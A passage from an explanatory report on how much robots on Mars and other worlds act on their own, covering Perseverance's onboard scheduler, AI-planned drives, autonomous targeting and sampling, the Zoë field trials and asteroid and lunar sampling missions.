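*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols by December 2025. No anomaly has forced the team back to fixed timetables, although the team has used them when the Sun blocked communication with Mars. Gaines counted five incident reports from the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. Two of the five reports involved a lost activity.

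The planner added nearly 800 metres of driving that year. Drives could start sooner when earlier work finished early, and could last longer when the battery held more charge than the team on Earth had predicted. The largest gain on a single drive was 75 metres. A drive in autumn 2023 went 70 metres farther than predicted and freed a whole sol for other work.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that found the planner has raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10 percent. Such a gain could come from optional activities. In Chien's 2025 talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, an informal analysis of more than 300 sols found that 96 percent of optional activities had run, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities that people had directly requested.

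That estimate leaves out the benefit Chien considers more valuable, which is less time spent recharging. Perseverance sometimes has to spend a sol recharging before continuing its main work. The planner often leaves it with more charge at the end of a sol, so the rover needs fewer of these breaks and reaches its next target sooner. However, a count of activities doesn't measure their value. Scientists may not learn 8 percent more about Mars from 8 percent more activities, especially if the extra ones are routine observations of the atmosphere.

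Some observations have also improved. SHERLOC, an instrument on the arm that looks for organic chemicals, works best within a narrow range of temperatures. Under fixed timetables it was often too warm, because human planners started the heating early to be safe. The onboard planner can start heating later on a mild day and begin measuring as soon as the instrument is ready.

In the first months, the rover still had to discard about 20 percent of the saved energy because the battery was too full to store it. The program can also waste energy by keeping the computer awake to stop the battery from charging beyond 99.999 percent. Waldram notes that this drains the battery more than shedding the excess power would.

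Most of these results come from the planner's developers, but the basic advantage is easy to explain. The planner can use the fact that a drive ended at 12:20, whereas the team on Earth had to write its timetable the day before. This is a clear gain over delayed control, but an engineer watching the rover live could also have sent it to sleep early, and might have noticed that moving the panorama would make room for the sky observation.

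### Is the scheduler adaptive?

The On Board Planner meets the earlier definition of adaptive behaviour when it decides timing. It measures temperatures and battery charge, tracks which activities have finished, and produces timetables that no person wrote. Designers could not have prepared every possible timetable as a branch in a script because there are too many.

The scheduler has much less choice about what the rover does. It can run or skip an optional activity, but it cannot add one that isn't on the list. Waldram's team promised the mission's scientists that "YOU control the content (as always)". If the rover drove past an extraordinary rock, the scheduler on its own would not change the day's plan, because separate software chooses targets.

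One of the planner's successes shows this limit. It once ran an optional film of dust devils, small whirlwinds that raise dust, two hours earlier than planned, which delighted a mission scientist because the new time was better for catching them. But the feature for preferred times was switched off, so the planner probably picked the better time by luck, because there was room for the film then.

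Chien also lists a possible sign of ancient life among the discoveries made under the planner's control. The rover drilled the sample from a rock called Cheyava Falls while the planner was running a three-sol plan. The planner scheduled the work but did not identify the rock as interesting.

The On Board Planner is therefore adaptive as a scheduler, in the same limited way that AutoNav is adaptive as a driver.

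### Two drives planned by an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints that the AI model Claude had chosen in place of human rover planners.

JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the main inputs as high-resolution orbital images and terrain-slope data. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous path between them. According to Anthropic, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then critiqued its work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL developed for its rovers.

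Engineers then ran their usual simulation of the rover, which tracked more than 500,000 variables to check that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict the rover's position and any hazards. The simulation's reliability depends on the accuracy of its terrain map. One part of the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, which were clearer in ground-level images than in orbital ones. Claude had not seen the ground-level images, so the engineers divided that part into shorter segments.

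JPL's account presents the planning as more independent than Anthropic's does. It says the route was created "without the input of human route planners" and that the model used the same imagery those planners rely on. Anthropic's account shows that the engineers had at least some pictures that Claude lacked and used them to make minor changes to the plan, so people did contribute to the final route.

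Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, for a total of 456 metres, somewhat more than the 400 or so that Anthropic reports. The second drive took two and a half hours and averaged about 98 metres an hour, close to the rover's usual speed when it steers itself.

The rover still made its own decisions during the drive. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows AutoNav comparing possible paths as it normally does. Claude could not respond to anything the rover met, but AutoNav could steer around a rock that the orbital pictures had missed. A successful drive therefore does not prove that every part of Claude's route was safe by itself.

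The two drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a usable route from orbital data. They do not show that it plans better than people, because neither JPL nor Anthropic compares the route with one that human planners drew for the same ground. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve their route-planning time, but this would not make the rover more autonomous.

Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (August 2026) suggests that NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes. Vandi Verma of JPL hopes such tools will eventually help rovers drive for kilometres at a time with less work for operators.

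### The people who remain

Scientists and engineers still choose where the rover goes, what it studies and which activities matter most. The On Board Planner has changed how they prepare a day's work, but in early 2025 daily planning still took 6.5 hours on average, longer than the project's goal of five hours.

The planner also created new work. More than 150 staff took part in over ten hours of training, and for about six months each planning shift included a specialist in the planner's behaviour. People still have to anticipate its weaknesses. For example, if an activity needs heating and its start time can shift by less than 15 minutes, the planning software on Earth adds a dummy activity 20 minutes earlier so that the heat is on in time.

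The robotic operations team, which has had up to 60 engineers, is responsible for driving, arm work and sampling. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 of them left between September 2024 and December 2025. Nine left because of layoffs and budget cuts, and four because of a change in remote-work rules. Most of the others left for different jobs, some within JPL.

The paper describes these 25 departures as a 53.2 percent reduction in team size, which implies that the team had 47 members beforehand. But the mission replaced ten of the people it lost, or 40 percent. That would leave about 32 engineers, a net reduction of about a third.

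The rover kept working during this period, which Maimone and colleagues call very productive, but they do not test whether its autonomy made up for the missing staff. The staff shortage added to the delay in testing the new driving software.

The rover's dependence on people became clearer in January 2025, when the Eaton fire destroyed neighbourhoods near JPL and the laboratory closed to everyone except emergency staff. The mission suspended operations for twelve days. When work resumed, more than a sixth of the robotic operations team could not yet return home, and colleagues took on extra shifts for months. The On Board Planner had been in regular use for over a year when the fire struck, but it could schedule only activities that people had sent.

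## Can a robot choose what is worth studying?

Perseverance's On Board Planner decides when the rover makes an observation, but people or other software have to decide what it observes. A robot can help make that choice by finding the kind of material scientists have asked for, adjusting a measurement in response to what it shows, or forming and revising an explanation of the evidence. NASA's Mars rovers routinely find requested material, and one instrument on Perseverance adjusts some of its own measurements. The evidence on whether robots can explain what they find comes from Earth, where a rover called Zoë tried to work out how the ground had formed at desert sites in Arizona and Utah.

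### Finding what scientists asked for

Curiosity and Perseverance each carry a laser that turns a spot of rock into glowing plasma from several metres away, and an instrument (ChemCam on Curiosity, SuperCam on Perseverance) that measures the rock's composition from the light. ChemCam's spot is usually less than a millimetre across, so somebody has to choose exactly where it lands. Scientists choose from pictures, which after a drive reach Earth only shortly before the next day's planning. In the meantime the rover could photograph the landscape or the sky, or fire the laser blind, with no guarantee of hitting something useful.

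AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover use that time to pick its own laser targets. NASA first ran it on Opportunity in 2010, and Curiosity has used it routinely since May 2016. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, explain the steps:

1. The rover photographs the ground with its navigation cameras.
2. A program called Rockster looks for sharp edges in the picture and joins them into closed outlines. Each outline is a candidate target.
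3. AEGIS measures properties of each candidate, such as brightness, shape and distance.
4. It rejects candidates that are too small or out of range. It also rejects any that would point the laser at the rover or the telescope too near the Sun.
5. It ranks the rest by how closely they match a profile that scientists have set.
6. It aims the instrument at the best match and takes the measurement.

AEGIS takes between 150 and 450 seconds to find and rank targets on the rover's slow processor, according to NASA JPL. On 14 July 2016, Curiosity finished a 13-metre drive with AEGIS set to look for bright outcrop, because the darker rocks in that area tended to be loose. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* describes how the rover picked a rock and fired its laser at a grid of nine points on it less than 30 minutes after taking the picture.

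Francis, Estlin and colleagues reported in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) that AEGIS selected the material scientists most wanted more than 93 percent of the time over 2.5 kilometres of driving. They expected untargeted pointing to hit that material about 24 percent of the time. Over the first four years, AEGIS stayed above 86 percent, compared with less than 20 percent for untargeted pointing.

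These percentages measure how well AEGIS follows instructions, not how much scientists learned from the readings. The scientists wanted bedrock from the Murray formation, a banded mudstone that ancient lakes may have laid down. According to *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*, they hoped that changes in its chemistry would reveal changes in the water. AEGIS had no information about lakes or water and looked for outlines with the right appearance.

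Blind pointing is also a weak baseline, since scientists who could see the scene would presumably hit bedrock almost every time they tried. A harder test would be to give AEGIS and a group of geologists the same pictures, then have other geologists rate the chosen targets without knowing who or what had picked them.

AEGIS improves on what people can do from Earth in one job, which is aiming at very small targets. Mineral veins on Mars are often less than 5 millimetres wide, and the mast's pointing is uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or a centimetre at five metres. Scientists can therefore pick the right vein and still miss it. In a second mode, AEGIS takes a close-up picture, finds the vein and corrects the aim. Francis and Estlin wrote in 2018 that it had improved the aim in every run up to then.

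### Half the targets on a long drive

Perseverance has used AEGIS since 2022, usually with a profile that favours pale outcrop. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the system's failures. If a scene has no outcrop and only a few small, dark rocks, AEGIS may choose a patch of pale soil between them because Rockster has drawn an outline around it. On one occasion, the rover stopped on a slope with the low Sun in the picture. AEGIS found few candidates and rejected them all, so the team pointed the camera away from the west on later drives.

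Scientists still rely heavily on AEGIS. While Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometres in 83 sols, SuperCam measured 112 targets of this kind, and AEGIS chose 56 of them. In 12 of the 48 plans sent to the rover, AEGIS chose every target. Long drives left little time for targets that people had chosen, and AEGIS filled the time after the drives, so the even split does not mean that its choices were as good as the scientists'.

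Taking more readings leads to more discoveries. Curiosity's average number of laser shots rose from 255 to 311 per sol after it began using AEGIS, an increase of 22 percent (NASA JPL gives 25 percent). One target that AEGIS chose had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had measured. Another, chosen on Perseverance, was the first silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system found in Jezero crater.

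But AEGIS chose those rocks using navigation camera images, which cannot show chlorine or silica. The laser later revealed the chemistry, and because AEGIS only selects targets, people had to interpret the results and recognise that they mattered.

It also cannot look for something that nobody has described. In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers*, Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues (2020) argue that a rover in a new environment should look for unfamiliar things as well as matches to a predefined target. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target* compares five ways of detecting novelty, using 6,630 candidate targets from Curiosity's pictures that AEGIS had also considered. Novelty is only a rough guide to importance, however, because the software may pick out an odd shadow and miss a rock that would settle a geological debate but looks like its neighbours.

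### Changing a measurement partway through

PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the end of Perseverance's arm, continues to make choices during a scan, unlike AEGIS, which makes none after the laser fires. PIXL shines X-rays at a rock and identifies many of its elements from the X-rays that come back. A common scan covers an area of 5 by 7 millimetres, measures 2,337 points for 10 seconds each, and takes about ten hours overnight. Measuring every point for 40 seconds instead would add more than 19 hours.

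PIXL saves longer readings for points that look promising. As Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (2024), the software reduces each spectrum from 4,096 channels to 22 bands, most of which correspond to one element. A typical rule for choosing points multiplies each band by a weight and adds up the results. If the total, adjusted for the overall strength of the spectrum, passes a threshold, PIXL measures the same point for another 30 seconds.

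The researchers trained the weights on earlier PIXL scans whose composition scientists had already worked out. In the chromium rule, for instance, the chromium band has by far the largest weight. The rules stay fixed during a scan, so PIXL can respond to a mineral without learning from it.

The extra 30 seconds doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. The signal, a count of X-rays, grows in proportion to time, while its random error grows only with the square root of time:

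improvement = √(40 / 10) = 2

If 10 seconds gives 100 counts with a random error of about 10, then 40 seconds gives 400 counts with an error of about 20. The error falls from 10 percent of the signal to 5 percent.

Lawson and colleagues checked the rules against about 13,300 points that PIXL measured on Mars in 2023. They counted a point as a hit if it triggered a rule and later analysis on Earth found that rule's target material above a set concentration.

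| Rule | Points above the set concentration | Points the rule caught | Long readings on points below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 128 | 126 (98%) | 19 |
| Phosphorus | 58 | 54 (93%) | 22 |
| Titanium | 29 | 25 (86%) | 31 |
| Carbonates | 556 | 68 (12%) | 85 |

The paper reports false-positive rates below 0.7 percent, but those are percentages of the thousands of ordinary points. The share of long readings that were false positives is more useful for deciding how to spend scarce time. That share was 13 percent for chromium and 56 percent for carbonates.

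Carbonates are difficult because PIXL cannot detect carbon directly. Analysts on Earth infer them partly by comparing signals from the instrument's two detectors, but the onboard software adds those signals together and loses the difference. Copper was also difficult because most of its long readings came from X-rays scattering off crystals. Only four points, all in one scan, actually had high copper.

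Spinels, which are rich in chromium or titanium, and phosphate minerals benefited most, because they occur as rare, tiny grains. PIXL spent 39 to 263 percent more time on spinels and 44 to 300 percent more on phosphates. In one rock, the estimate of phosphorus oxide in the phosphate grains fell from 10.4 to 7.9 percent. In another, the longer readings showed that apparent traces of zinc and yttrium in the spinels were false. But most values did not change beyond their margin of error, and the longer readings revealed no new trace elements of interest in either group. Carbonate results did not change, because carbonates were so common in these scans that PIXL had already measured them at hundreds of points.

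A scan usually allows 45 long readings, which add 22.5 minutes in total, and PIXL takes one each time a rule fires until none are left. At a rock called Dragon's Egg, it had used them all by point 1,254 of 2,581. Simulations show that the zirconium rule would have fired correctly at three later points. A scientist who had seen the whole scan could have set aside time for those points, but would have had to send the instrument back. According to NASA JPL's *Here's How AI Is Changing NASA's Mars Rover Science*, avoiding such repeat scans is the method's main attraction.

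### Explaining how the ground formed

AEGIS and PIXL look for materials. In *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration* (2025), Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues gave a rover the task of working out where the materials had come from. They used Zoë, a two-metre, solar-powered rover from Carnegie Mellon University, at Black Point Lava Flow and Blue Canyon in Arizona, and a year later at Yellow Cat Flat in Utah.

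Five scientists prepared for each site without visiting it. They used aerial images to divide the ground into units and mapped its minerals from the air. They also gave Zoë six possible origins for each unit:

- deposits from rivers, lakes or seas
- deposits left by evaporating water
- metamorphism, including alteration at low temperatures
- alteration by hot water (hydrothermal)
- weathering, soil formation and other changes near the surface
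- igneous activity

Zoë stored these as a hypothesis map, which gives the relative probability of each origin at each place. When it took a spectrum, a program called Tetracorder identified minerals by matching dips in the reflected light to a spectral library. A table listed which origins could produce each mineral, and Zoë used the table to update the probabilities for the whole unit. It then drove to the most uncertain spot within 50 metres and repeated the process.

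The researchers compared three ways of working. In human-directed exploration, scientists chose each stop, studied the data for hours and could ask for more measurements before the rover moved on. In rover-directed exploration, Zoë chose most stops itself, though people set the start and end points. In the third, geologists acting as astronauts explored alongside the rover, with one astronaut in Arizona and two in Utah.

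Zoë's mast carried cameras and a spectrometer for visible and near-infrared light. The rover also had a gamma-ray spectrometer, and the field team used contact spectrometers, a close-up camera and a portable X-ray diffractometer. Zoë's own reasoning used only the visible and near-infrared spectra, and the other data went to the scientists.

The paper gives detailed rates only for Yellow Cat Flat:

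| | Human-directed | Rover-directed | With astronauts (rover only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (hours) | 20.9 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Mast spectra per hour | 12.4 | 42.9 | 18.5 |
| Rover images per hour | 11.5 | 42.0 | 9.8 |
| Stops per hour | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Distance per hour (km) | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The gap is wider per command cycle. The scientists issued new instructions at each stop, so human-directed exploration produced about 25 mast spectra per cycle. Zoë took about 195 per cycle, nearly eight times as many, for a total of about 390 over two daily cycles. These figures come from multiplying the paper's rates by its hours. The same calculation gives about 10 stops for the scientists and 41 for the rover, although the original design called for the same number for each.

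These figures would be different on Mars. Waiting for people would take longer there, since each cycle lasts at least a sol. But driving would also take up much more of a Mars rover's time, because Zoë can move at a metre a second, more than 20 times as fast as Perseverance.

### Were the rover's answers as good?

A geologist from outside the science team surveyed the sites independently and concluded that rivers and lakes had laid down the ground at Yellow Cat Flat, with some later low-grade metamorphism and soil formation. Zoë's starting map listed hot water and metamorphism as the most likely origins of most units. After taking measurements, Zoë rated river, lake or sea deposits as the most likely origin of every unit it assessed, although for one unit two alternatives were nearly as likely.

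The scientists described the same ground as sediment altered by hot water and then by low-grade metamorphism. They did not say how the sediment had arrived, so Zoë was more specific on that point, but its list had only one other category for sediment, evaporation. Zoë could not describe a sequence of events as the scientists did. It could only assign probabilities to several origins.

Zoë's probabilities settled within 10 to 20 measurements, and Noe Dobrea and colleagues say that the additional data did not affect the final interpretation. They measured scientific yield by the rate of data collection. More data may raise the chance of an unexpected find, but the experiment does not show that Zoë understood the site better than the scientists did.

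The comparison was also imperfect because the same scientists took part in all three arrangements, starting with the human-directed one. The researchers tried to limit the carry-over by fixing Zoë's starting map beforehand. At Yellow Cat Flat, however, the scientists reviewed Zoë's results after the first cycle and sent back a new map and new suggested stops, so Zoë's final answer there was partly their work.

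People also took the contact readings with hand-held instruments. To avoid influencing the rover-directed results, they measured a fixed point 20 centimetres in front of Zoë. Zoë therefore never had to pick a spot on a rock or place an instrument against it, and a robot arm would have needed time for both.

The astronauts collected samples, dug trenches and reached ground that Zoë could not. They averaged 2.8 planned stops an hour and could follow a layer of rock across the site. But Zoë broke down during this part of the test, and a member of the rover team stood in for it at some of the planned meetings. The researchers left the breakdowns out of the total time. The scientists already knew the site from the two earlier runs, so the researchers treated the astronauts' work as an addition to the rover's rather than comparing the two directly.

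### The mineral with a missing origin

The most revealing result was a mistake in the first season, when Zoë repeatedly assigned the ground a hydrothermal origin because it found kaolinite. This clay can form in hot water or through weathering near the surface, but the scientists' table linked it to hot water and left out weathering.

More measurements could not correct this. As a simplified example, suppose the two origins start out equally likely, and the faulty table lists kaolinite as twice as likely under hot water as under the other origin. After five kaolinite readings, the odds favour hot water by 32 to 1. If the table had listed kaolinite as equally likely under both, the odds would still be even.

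Zoë could request help when it found a mineral that fitted none of its hypotheses, but kaolinite fitted one, so it did not ask. Noe Dobrea and colleagues concluded that another round of review by the scientists would have exposed the error. For the second season, they expanded the table and reorganised it so that the rover could search many more minerals without slowing down.

Wang and colleagues argue that claims of autonomous scientific decision-making need a meaningful baseline. AEGIS is clearly better at finding a simple, well-described material than a team on Earth that cannot yet see the rocks. PIXL's best rules agree closely with the team's later analysis, but its carbonate rule falls far short. Neither result shows that a robot can judge what is worth studying. Zoë came closest to doing a scientist's work when it revised its interpretation of Yellow Cat Flat, but it could choose only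 among explanations that people had supplied, and people had to notice that one was missing. Robots do not yet match a science team at explaining what they find.

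## How far can robots handle, drill and collect material without help?

Perseverance can drill a core from a rock, bring it inside the rover and seal it in a tube without help from Earth. But people choose the exact spot, and they usually examine it over several Martian days before drilling begins. Other spacecraft have collected material from asteroids without anyone steering the final approach, though they touched the surface for only seconds.

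### Why contact is harder than driving

To drive safely, a rover mostly needs to know the shape of the ground. Drilling also depends on how hard the rock is, whether it will crack and how firmly it sits in the soil, and pictures show little of this. Ken Farley, deputy project scientist for Perseverance, called one rock that the rover ground down in June 2025 "weird" and "uncooperative", according to *Perseverance Grinds Rocks on Mars for Science* (2025).

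The drill also has to stay in place while it spins and hammers. *The Sampling and Caching Subsystem (SCS) for the Scientific Exploration of Jezero Crater* (Moeller, Jandura and colleagues, 2020) explains how Perseverance does this. Two tips called stabilizers rest on the rock, and the arm can press them down with at least 300 newtons, about the weight of 30 kilograms on Earth. A sensor near the end of the arm measures the force, so the rover can press as hard as it needs to and stop if the load gets too high.

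Choosing the force limits is also difficult. Before a drive, the rover pushes its arm into restraints on its body. On sol 279, the arm stopped while coming out of them because the sideways force exceeded the limit by one newton. Maimone and colleagues report that this force varies with the rover's tilt and temperature. Engineers raised the limit, but similar faults followed on sols 1235 and 1289. The engineers then used records of earlier arm movements to set limits for that position. The contact was harmless each time, but the rover could only compare the force with a limit that people had chosen.

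Many of these actions are also irreversible. A rover can often back away from a bad path, but it cannot repair a rock it has broken. Its sample tubes are also limited, and by spring 2025 only eight were left. Engineers have since developed a way to empty an unsealed tube so it can be reused if scientists find a better rock.

### One core, from target to sealed tube

Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations*, describe a standard 12-sol sequence that produces one ground-down patch and two cores from the same area. The decisions divide as follows:

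| Step | People decide | The rover decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a rock | Whether it is interesting, large and stable enough | |
| Approach it | Where to park | |
| Choose where to grind | The point and the depth | |
| Grind a patch | Whether to start gently | How hard to press and hammer |
| Study the patch | Where to place the instruments | Which points PIXL measures for longer |
| Choose where to drill | Two points | |
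| Drill a core | The depth, usually 66 millimetres | How hard to press and hammer, and how fast to turn |
| Seal the tube | The minimum length of core, and what to do with a shorter one | Whether the core is long enough to seal |

People do most of their work before the drill moves. Software on Earth colours pictures of the rock from red to green to show where the surface is flat enough. Engineers choose up to four candidate points and check each one's slope, roughness and distance to the edge of the rock. They then ask for close-up pictures and check them for pebbles and cracks.

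People also check the rock after grinding, because it may have broken unpredictably. Two of the arm's instruments, PIXL and SHERLOC, operate with only a few millimetres of clearance, so they could hit a raised edge. *Navigating a Slanted River on Mars* (2025) describes one broken patch that PIXL could reach but that looked riskier for SHERLOC. The team photographed it from another angle, built a model of the cracks and found a safe way to place SHERLOC.

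Once people have approved a drilling point, the rover can do the rest in a single command cycle. Its arm docks with a carousel on the front of the rover to collect a drill bit with an empty tube inside, then docks again after drilling to return the bit. The parts have known shapes, and four posts on the drill slide into matching cones on the carousel. Engineers ran almost 2,000 docking trials on Earth, according to SciTechDaily.

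A smaller arm inside the rover then removes the tube. JPL's *The Extraordinary Sample-Gathering System of NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover* describes how the system photographs the tube, pushes a rod into it to measure the sample, fits a seal and stores the tube. If the core is too short, the rover leaves the tube unsealed until people decide whether to keep it.

### A drill that responds to the rock

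Moving the tube is largely scripted, but drilling is adaptive. The software adjusts the drilling to maintain a set speed of progress through the rock. It moves to a higher drilling level if progress is too slow and a lower one if it is too fast, changing the pressure on the bit, the hammering frequency and the rotation speed together.

The levels for coring run from 0 to 21. Below level 3, the drill turns without hammering, and at level 21 the software stops it for lack of progress, as happened at a target called Atsah. The first five millimetres of drilling help set the starting level for a core. The first two millimetres of grinding are less informative because the wide bit mostly touches bumps on the surface, so people choose a normal or gentle start for grinding.

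That choice mattered when Perseverance reached the river delta, where some rocks broke apart during grinding and made it difficult or impossible to place the instruments safely. The team switched to the gentle start, and the next patches, at two other targets, held together. The drill could adjust its force within seconds, but people noticed that the rocks kept breaking and changed the starting level.

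### An empty tube, loose pebbles and a stuck seal

A rover can complete its sampling sequence without collecting a sample, as Perseverance did on its first attempt to collect a core in August 2021. It drilled the hole and sealed the tube, but pictures showed that the tube contained no rock. The team concluded that the rock had crumbled to powder. For the next attempt, NASA added a pause after drilling so that people could look into the tube before the rover continued.

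The parts inside the rover can also fail. On sol 306, the drill could not push a bit containing a core back into the carousel. Pictures showed pebbles around the holder, probably from the bit. Engineers slowed the carousel to prevent damage from a jam, then cleared the pebbles by turning it and driving the rover. They also deliberately emptied the tube. Since then, the drill has shaken pebbles loose well away from the carousel, and the rover has checked for jams before turning the carousel at full speed.

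In October 2022, a seal for another core did not come out of its dispenser, although the same step had worked 17 times before. NASA's *Sealing Sample 14* gives the tolerance between tube and seal as 0.002 millimetres, so a little dust may have been enough to block the seal. The rover detected the missing seal and stored the open tube safely. People worked out the likely cause and had the rover clean the tube with a tool it had not used before on Mars. The first three attempts to fit the seal failed, but the force needed to insert it decreased.

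In both cases, the rover could detect the failure but needed people to diagnose it.

### How the drill slips

By 21 December 2025, Perseverance had ground 56 patches of rock and sealed 31 tubes. Twenty-five held rock cores, two held loose soil and one held Martian air. The other three were witness tubes, which record what the sampling equipment has been exposed to. The rover took its next sample on 24 October 2026, its first in over a year, according to The Planetary Society's *Mars rover samples what could be one of the oldest rocks*. Engineers found a new way for Curiosity to drill after a mechanism failed, and that rover had made 49 holes by November 2026 (NASA, 2026).

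A common fault while grinding is stabilizer slip, when the tips resting on the rock suddenly move. Friction holds the tips in place, and the harder the arm presses, the more sideways force they can resist. In a simplified example where they slip once the sideways force exceeds half the force pressing them down, they can resist 175 newtons when the arm presses at 350 newtons, the usual force for grinding. If the arm's force falls to 246 newtons, they can resist only 123.

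The arm creates this pressure by pushing toward a point slightly past the surface, which bends the arm a little, like a spring. If a tip slides into a dip, the arm straightens and presses less hard, so the tips have less grip and can slide further. When the forces go outside their limits, the rover stops.

On sol 1456, in March 2025, the rover's drill slipped early on at a target called Great Mountain, lost 104 newtons of force and did not produce a usable patch. Engineers had noticed that the surface was rougher than their guidelines allowed, but the team accepted the risk because the scientists were so interested in the rock. This was a failure of human judgement as much as of the rover, since the team knew the risk.

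Pressure can also drop when the tips have not slipped. On sol 1663 the whole rock sank into the soil, but the rover still finished the patch. On sol 1565 a small rock moved across the ground during grinding until the arm stopped, but the bit had already gone deep enough for scientists to study the exposed rock. The team had expected that the rock might turn and had judged that the worst likely outcome was a fault, not damage.

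Slipping rarely damages the rover, but recovery often takes one or more sols. People have to wait for the data, confirm what happened and check the arm before sending new commands. If they need more pictures to choose another spot, they wait another cycle. An operator in live control could lift the drill and try again within minutes.

### A few seconds on an asteroid

A spacecraft sampling an asteroid cannot wait for instructions from Earth during contact. The asteroid's gravity is so weak that the spacecraft can bounce off or drift, and a radio signal may take more than 15 minutes to reach Earth. Wang and colleagues point out that the disturbance from contact also affects whether the spacecraft keeps the material it collects.

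Japan's Hayabusa2 reached the asteroid Ryugu in 2018 and found far more boulders than its designers had expected. The team postponed the landing by about four months, practised descents and dropped a reflective marker near the chosen site. During the landing in February 2019, people on Earth helped guide the spacecraft until it was about 45 metres up. It then guided itself, tracking the marker with a camera and using lasers to line itself up with the surface. It touched down inside a circle six metres wide, fired a small metal bullet to throw up material, and then left. After a second landing that July, it brought about 5.4 grams back to Earth, more than 50 times the required 0.1 grams.

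NASA's OSIRIS-REx had a similar problem at the asteroid Bennu, where the safe part of the chosen site was only about 16 metres across. Its team mapped the site in detail and rehearsed the descent twice in 2020. On 20 October that year, the spacecraft compared its pictures with stored images of rocks and craters to predict where it would land. If the predicted spot had been dangerous, it would have backed away by itself. It touched Bennu within a metre of its target, released nitrogen to stir up material and fired its thrusters to leave after about six seconds.

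OSIRIS-REx handled the contact alone, but people took over again once it had left the asteroid. Pictures showed stones holding open a flap on the collector and material drifting out. To save the rest, the team cancelled a planned measurement of the sample's mass and put the collector into its return capsule early, checking pictures and data between steps. The capsule brought back 121.6 grams, about twice the required amount.

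### Working on the Moon with people close behind

The Moon is close enough that people on Earth could make some of the decisions for China's Chang'e-5. The spacecraft landed in December 2020 with a drill to collect material from below the surface and an arm to scoop up soil. Engineers used its pictures to recreate the landing site in a laboratory, where they could test the arm's movements before the lander carried them out.

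The drill was meant to reach two metres but met resistance and reached only about one. The arm then collected soil from several places. The mission returned 1,731 grams of the planned two kilograms. It could continue after the problem with the drill because it had a second way to collect material.

Chang'e-6 repeated the method on the far side of the Moon in June 2024 and returned 1,935 grams of material. The Moon blocked direct contact with Earth, so a satellite relayed the signals. Engineers again modelled the site on Earth, but they also gave the lander more onboard automation so that it would need fewer commands. People remained closely involved because they didn't know the lander's surroundings until it had landed.

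### Robot arms and servicing craft in orbit

Objects in orbit are usually easier to model than rocks, because engineers have drawings of them. In 2007, the American Orbital Express mission tested two satellites designed to fit together. People had to approve the next step at many points in the early tests and at fewer points in later ones. One satellite used cameras and other sensors to approach its partner, caught it with a robot arm, transferred fuel and replaced a battery and a computer.

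Northrop Grumman's two Mission Extension Vehicles docked with satellites that were not designed for docking. Each used cameras and laser measurements to approach, then pushed a probe into the satellite's engine nozzle and gripped it from inside. People authorised the approach in stages. The first docking, in 2020, was a safer trial for the second, in 2021, because it took place in a little-used orbit away from working satellites. Both vehicles then took over steering for their satellites, which extended the satellites' working lives.

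General repair has developed more slowly. NASA cancelled OSAM-1, a mission to refuel an old satellite with robot arms, in 2024 after delays and rising costs. Northrop Grumman planned to launch a servicing craft with two arms in 2026. On the International Space Station, controllers on the ground direct much of the work of Canadarm2, a large robot arm, and Dextre, a two-handed robot. Astronauts have also steered Canadarm2 by hand to catch cargo craft. People remain involved even though the station's parts are familiar, because mistakes could endanger the crew.

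### When can a robot do without help?

Onboard control has worked best when contact was brief and engineers could model it beforehand, as in the asteroid landings and the dockings. People have stayed more closely involved where the material and its shape varied, as on Mars and the Moon, though both patterns have exceptions.

Japan's first Hayabusa mission had trouble during a similarly brief contact with the asteroid Itokawa in 2005. The spacecraft sat on the surface for about half an hour without its controllers realising and apparently never fired its sampling bullet, but it still brought home more than a thousand tiny grains. Perseverance's stuck seal was another failure in a mechanism that engineers understood well.

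OSIRIS-REx succeeded although its team had misjudged the surface of Bennu. The collector sank about half a metre into loose material, but the spacecraft could still leave because it used its thrusters instead of pushing off from firm ground. Perseverance's drill is a more ordinary exception, since it adapts to rocks that nobody has touched before.

In these cases, the robot's ability to measure what was going wrong and stop or retreat safely mattered more than how well engineers knew the material. A drill can measure its own progress and reduce its force, but people look for cracks and decide whether the risk is worth taking because the drill cannot measure in advance whether a rock will split.

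Software may soon do some of that work. JPL engineers have written a program called Target Wizard, which runs on Earth and does most of the checks for a grinding target in seconds instead of hours. It helped shorten the standard procedure from three planning cycles to two. The first six patches made this way had no false alarms, and both instruments could reach all of them. But people still proposed the targets, so these results do not show whether the rover could choose a safe and useful spot by itself.

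## What happens when a robot meets a problem nobody planned for?

A robot on Mars or in deep space usually responds to an unexpected problem by stopping, keeping itself safe and waiting for instructions. People on Earth then work out what went wrong and sometimes invent a new procedure. This works well when the robot can wait, but a helicopter in flight or a lander about to touch down doesn't have time.

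### How fault protection works

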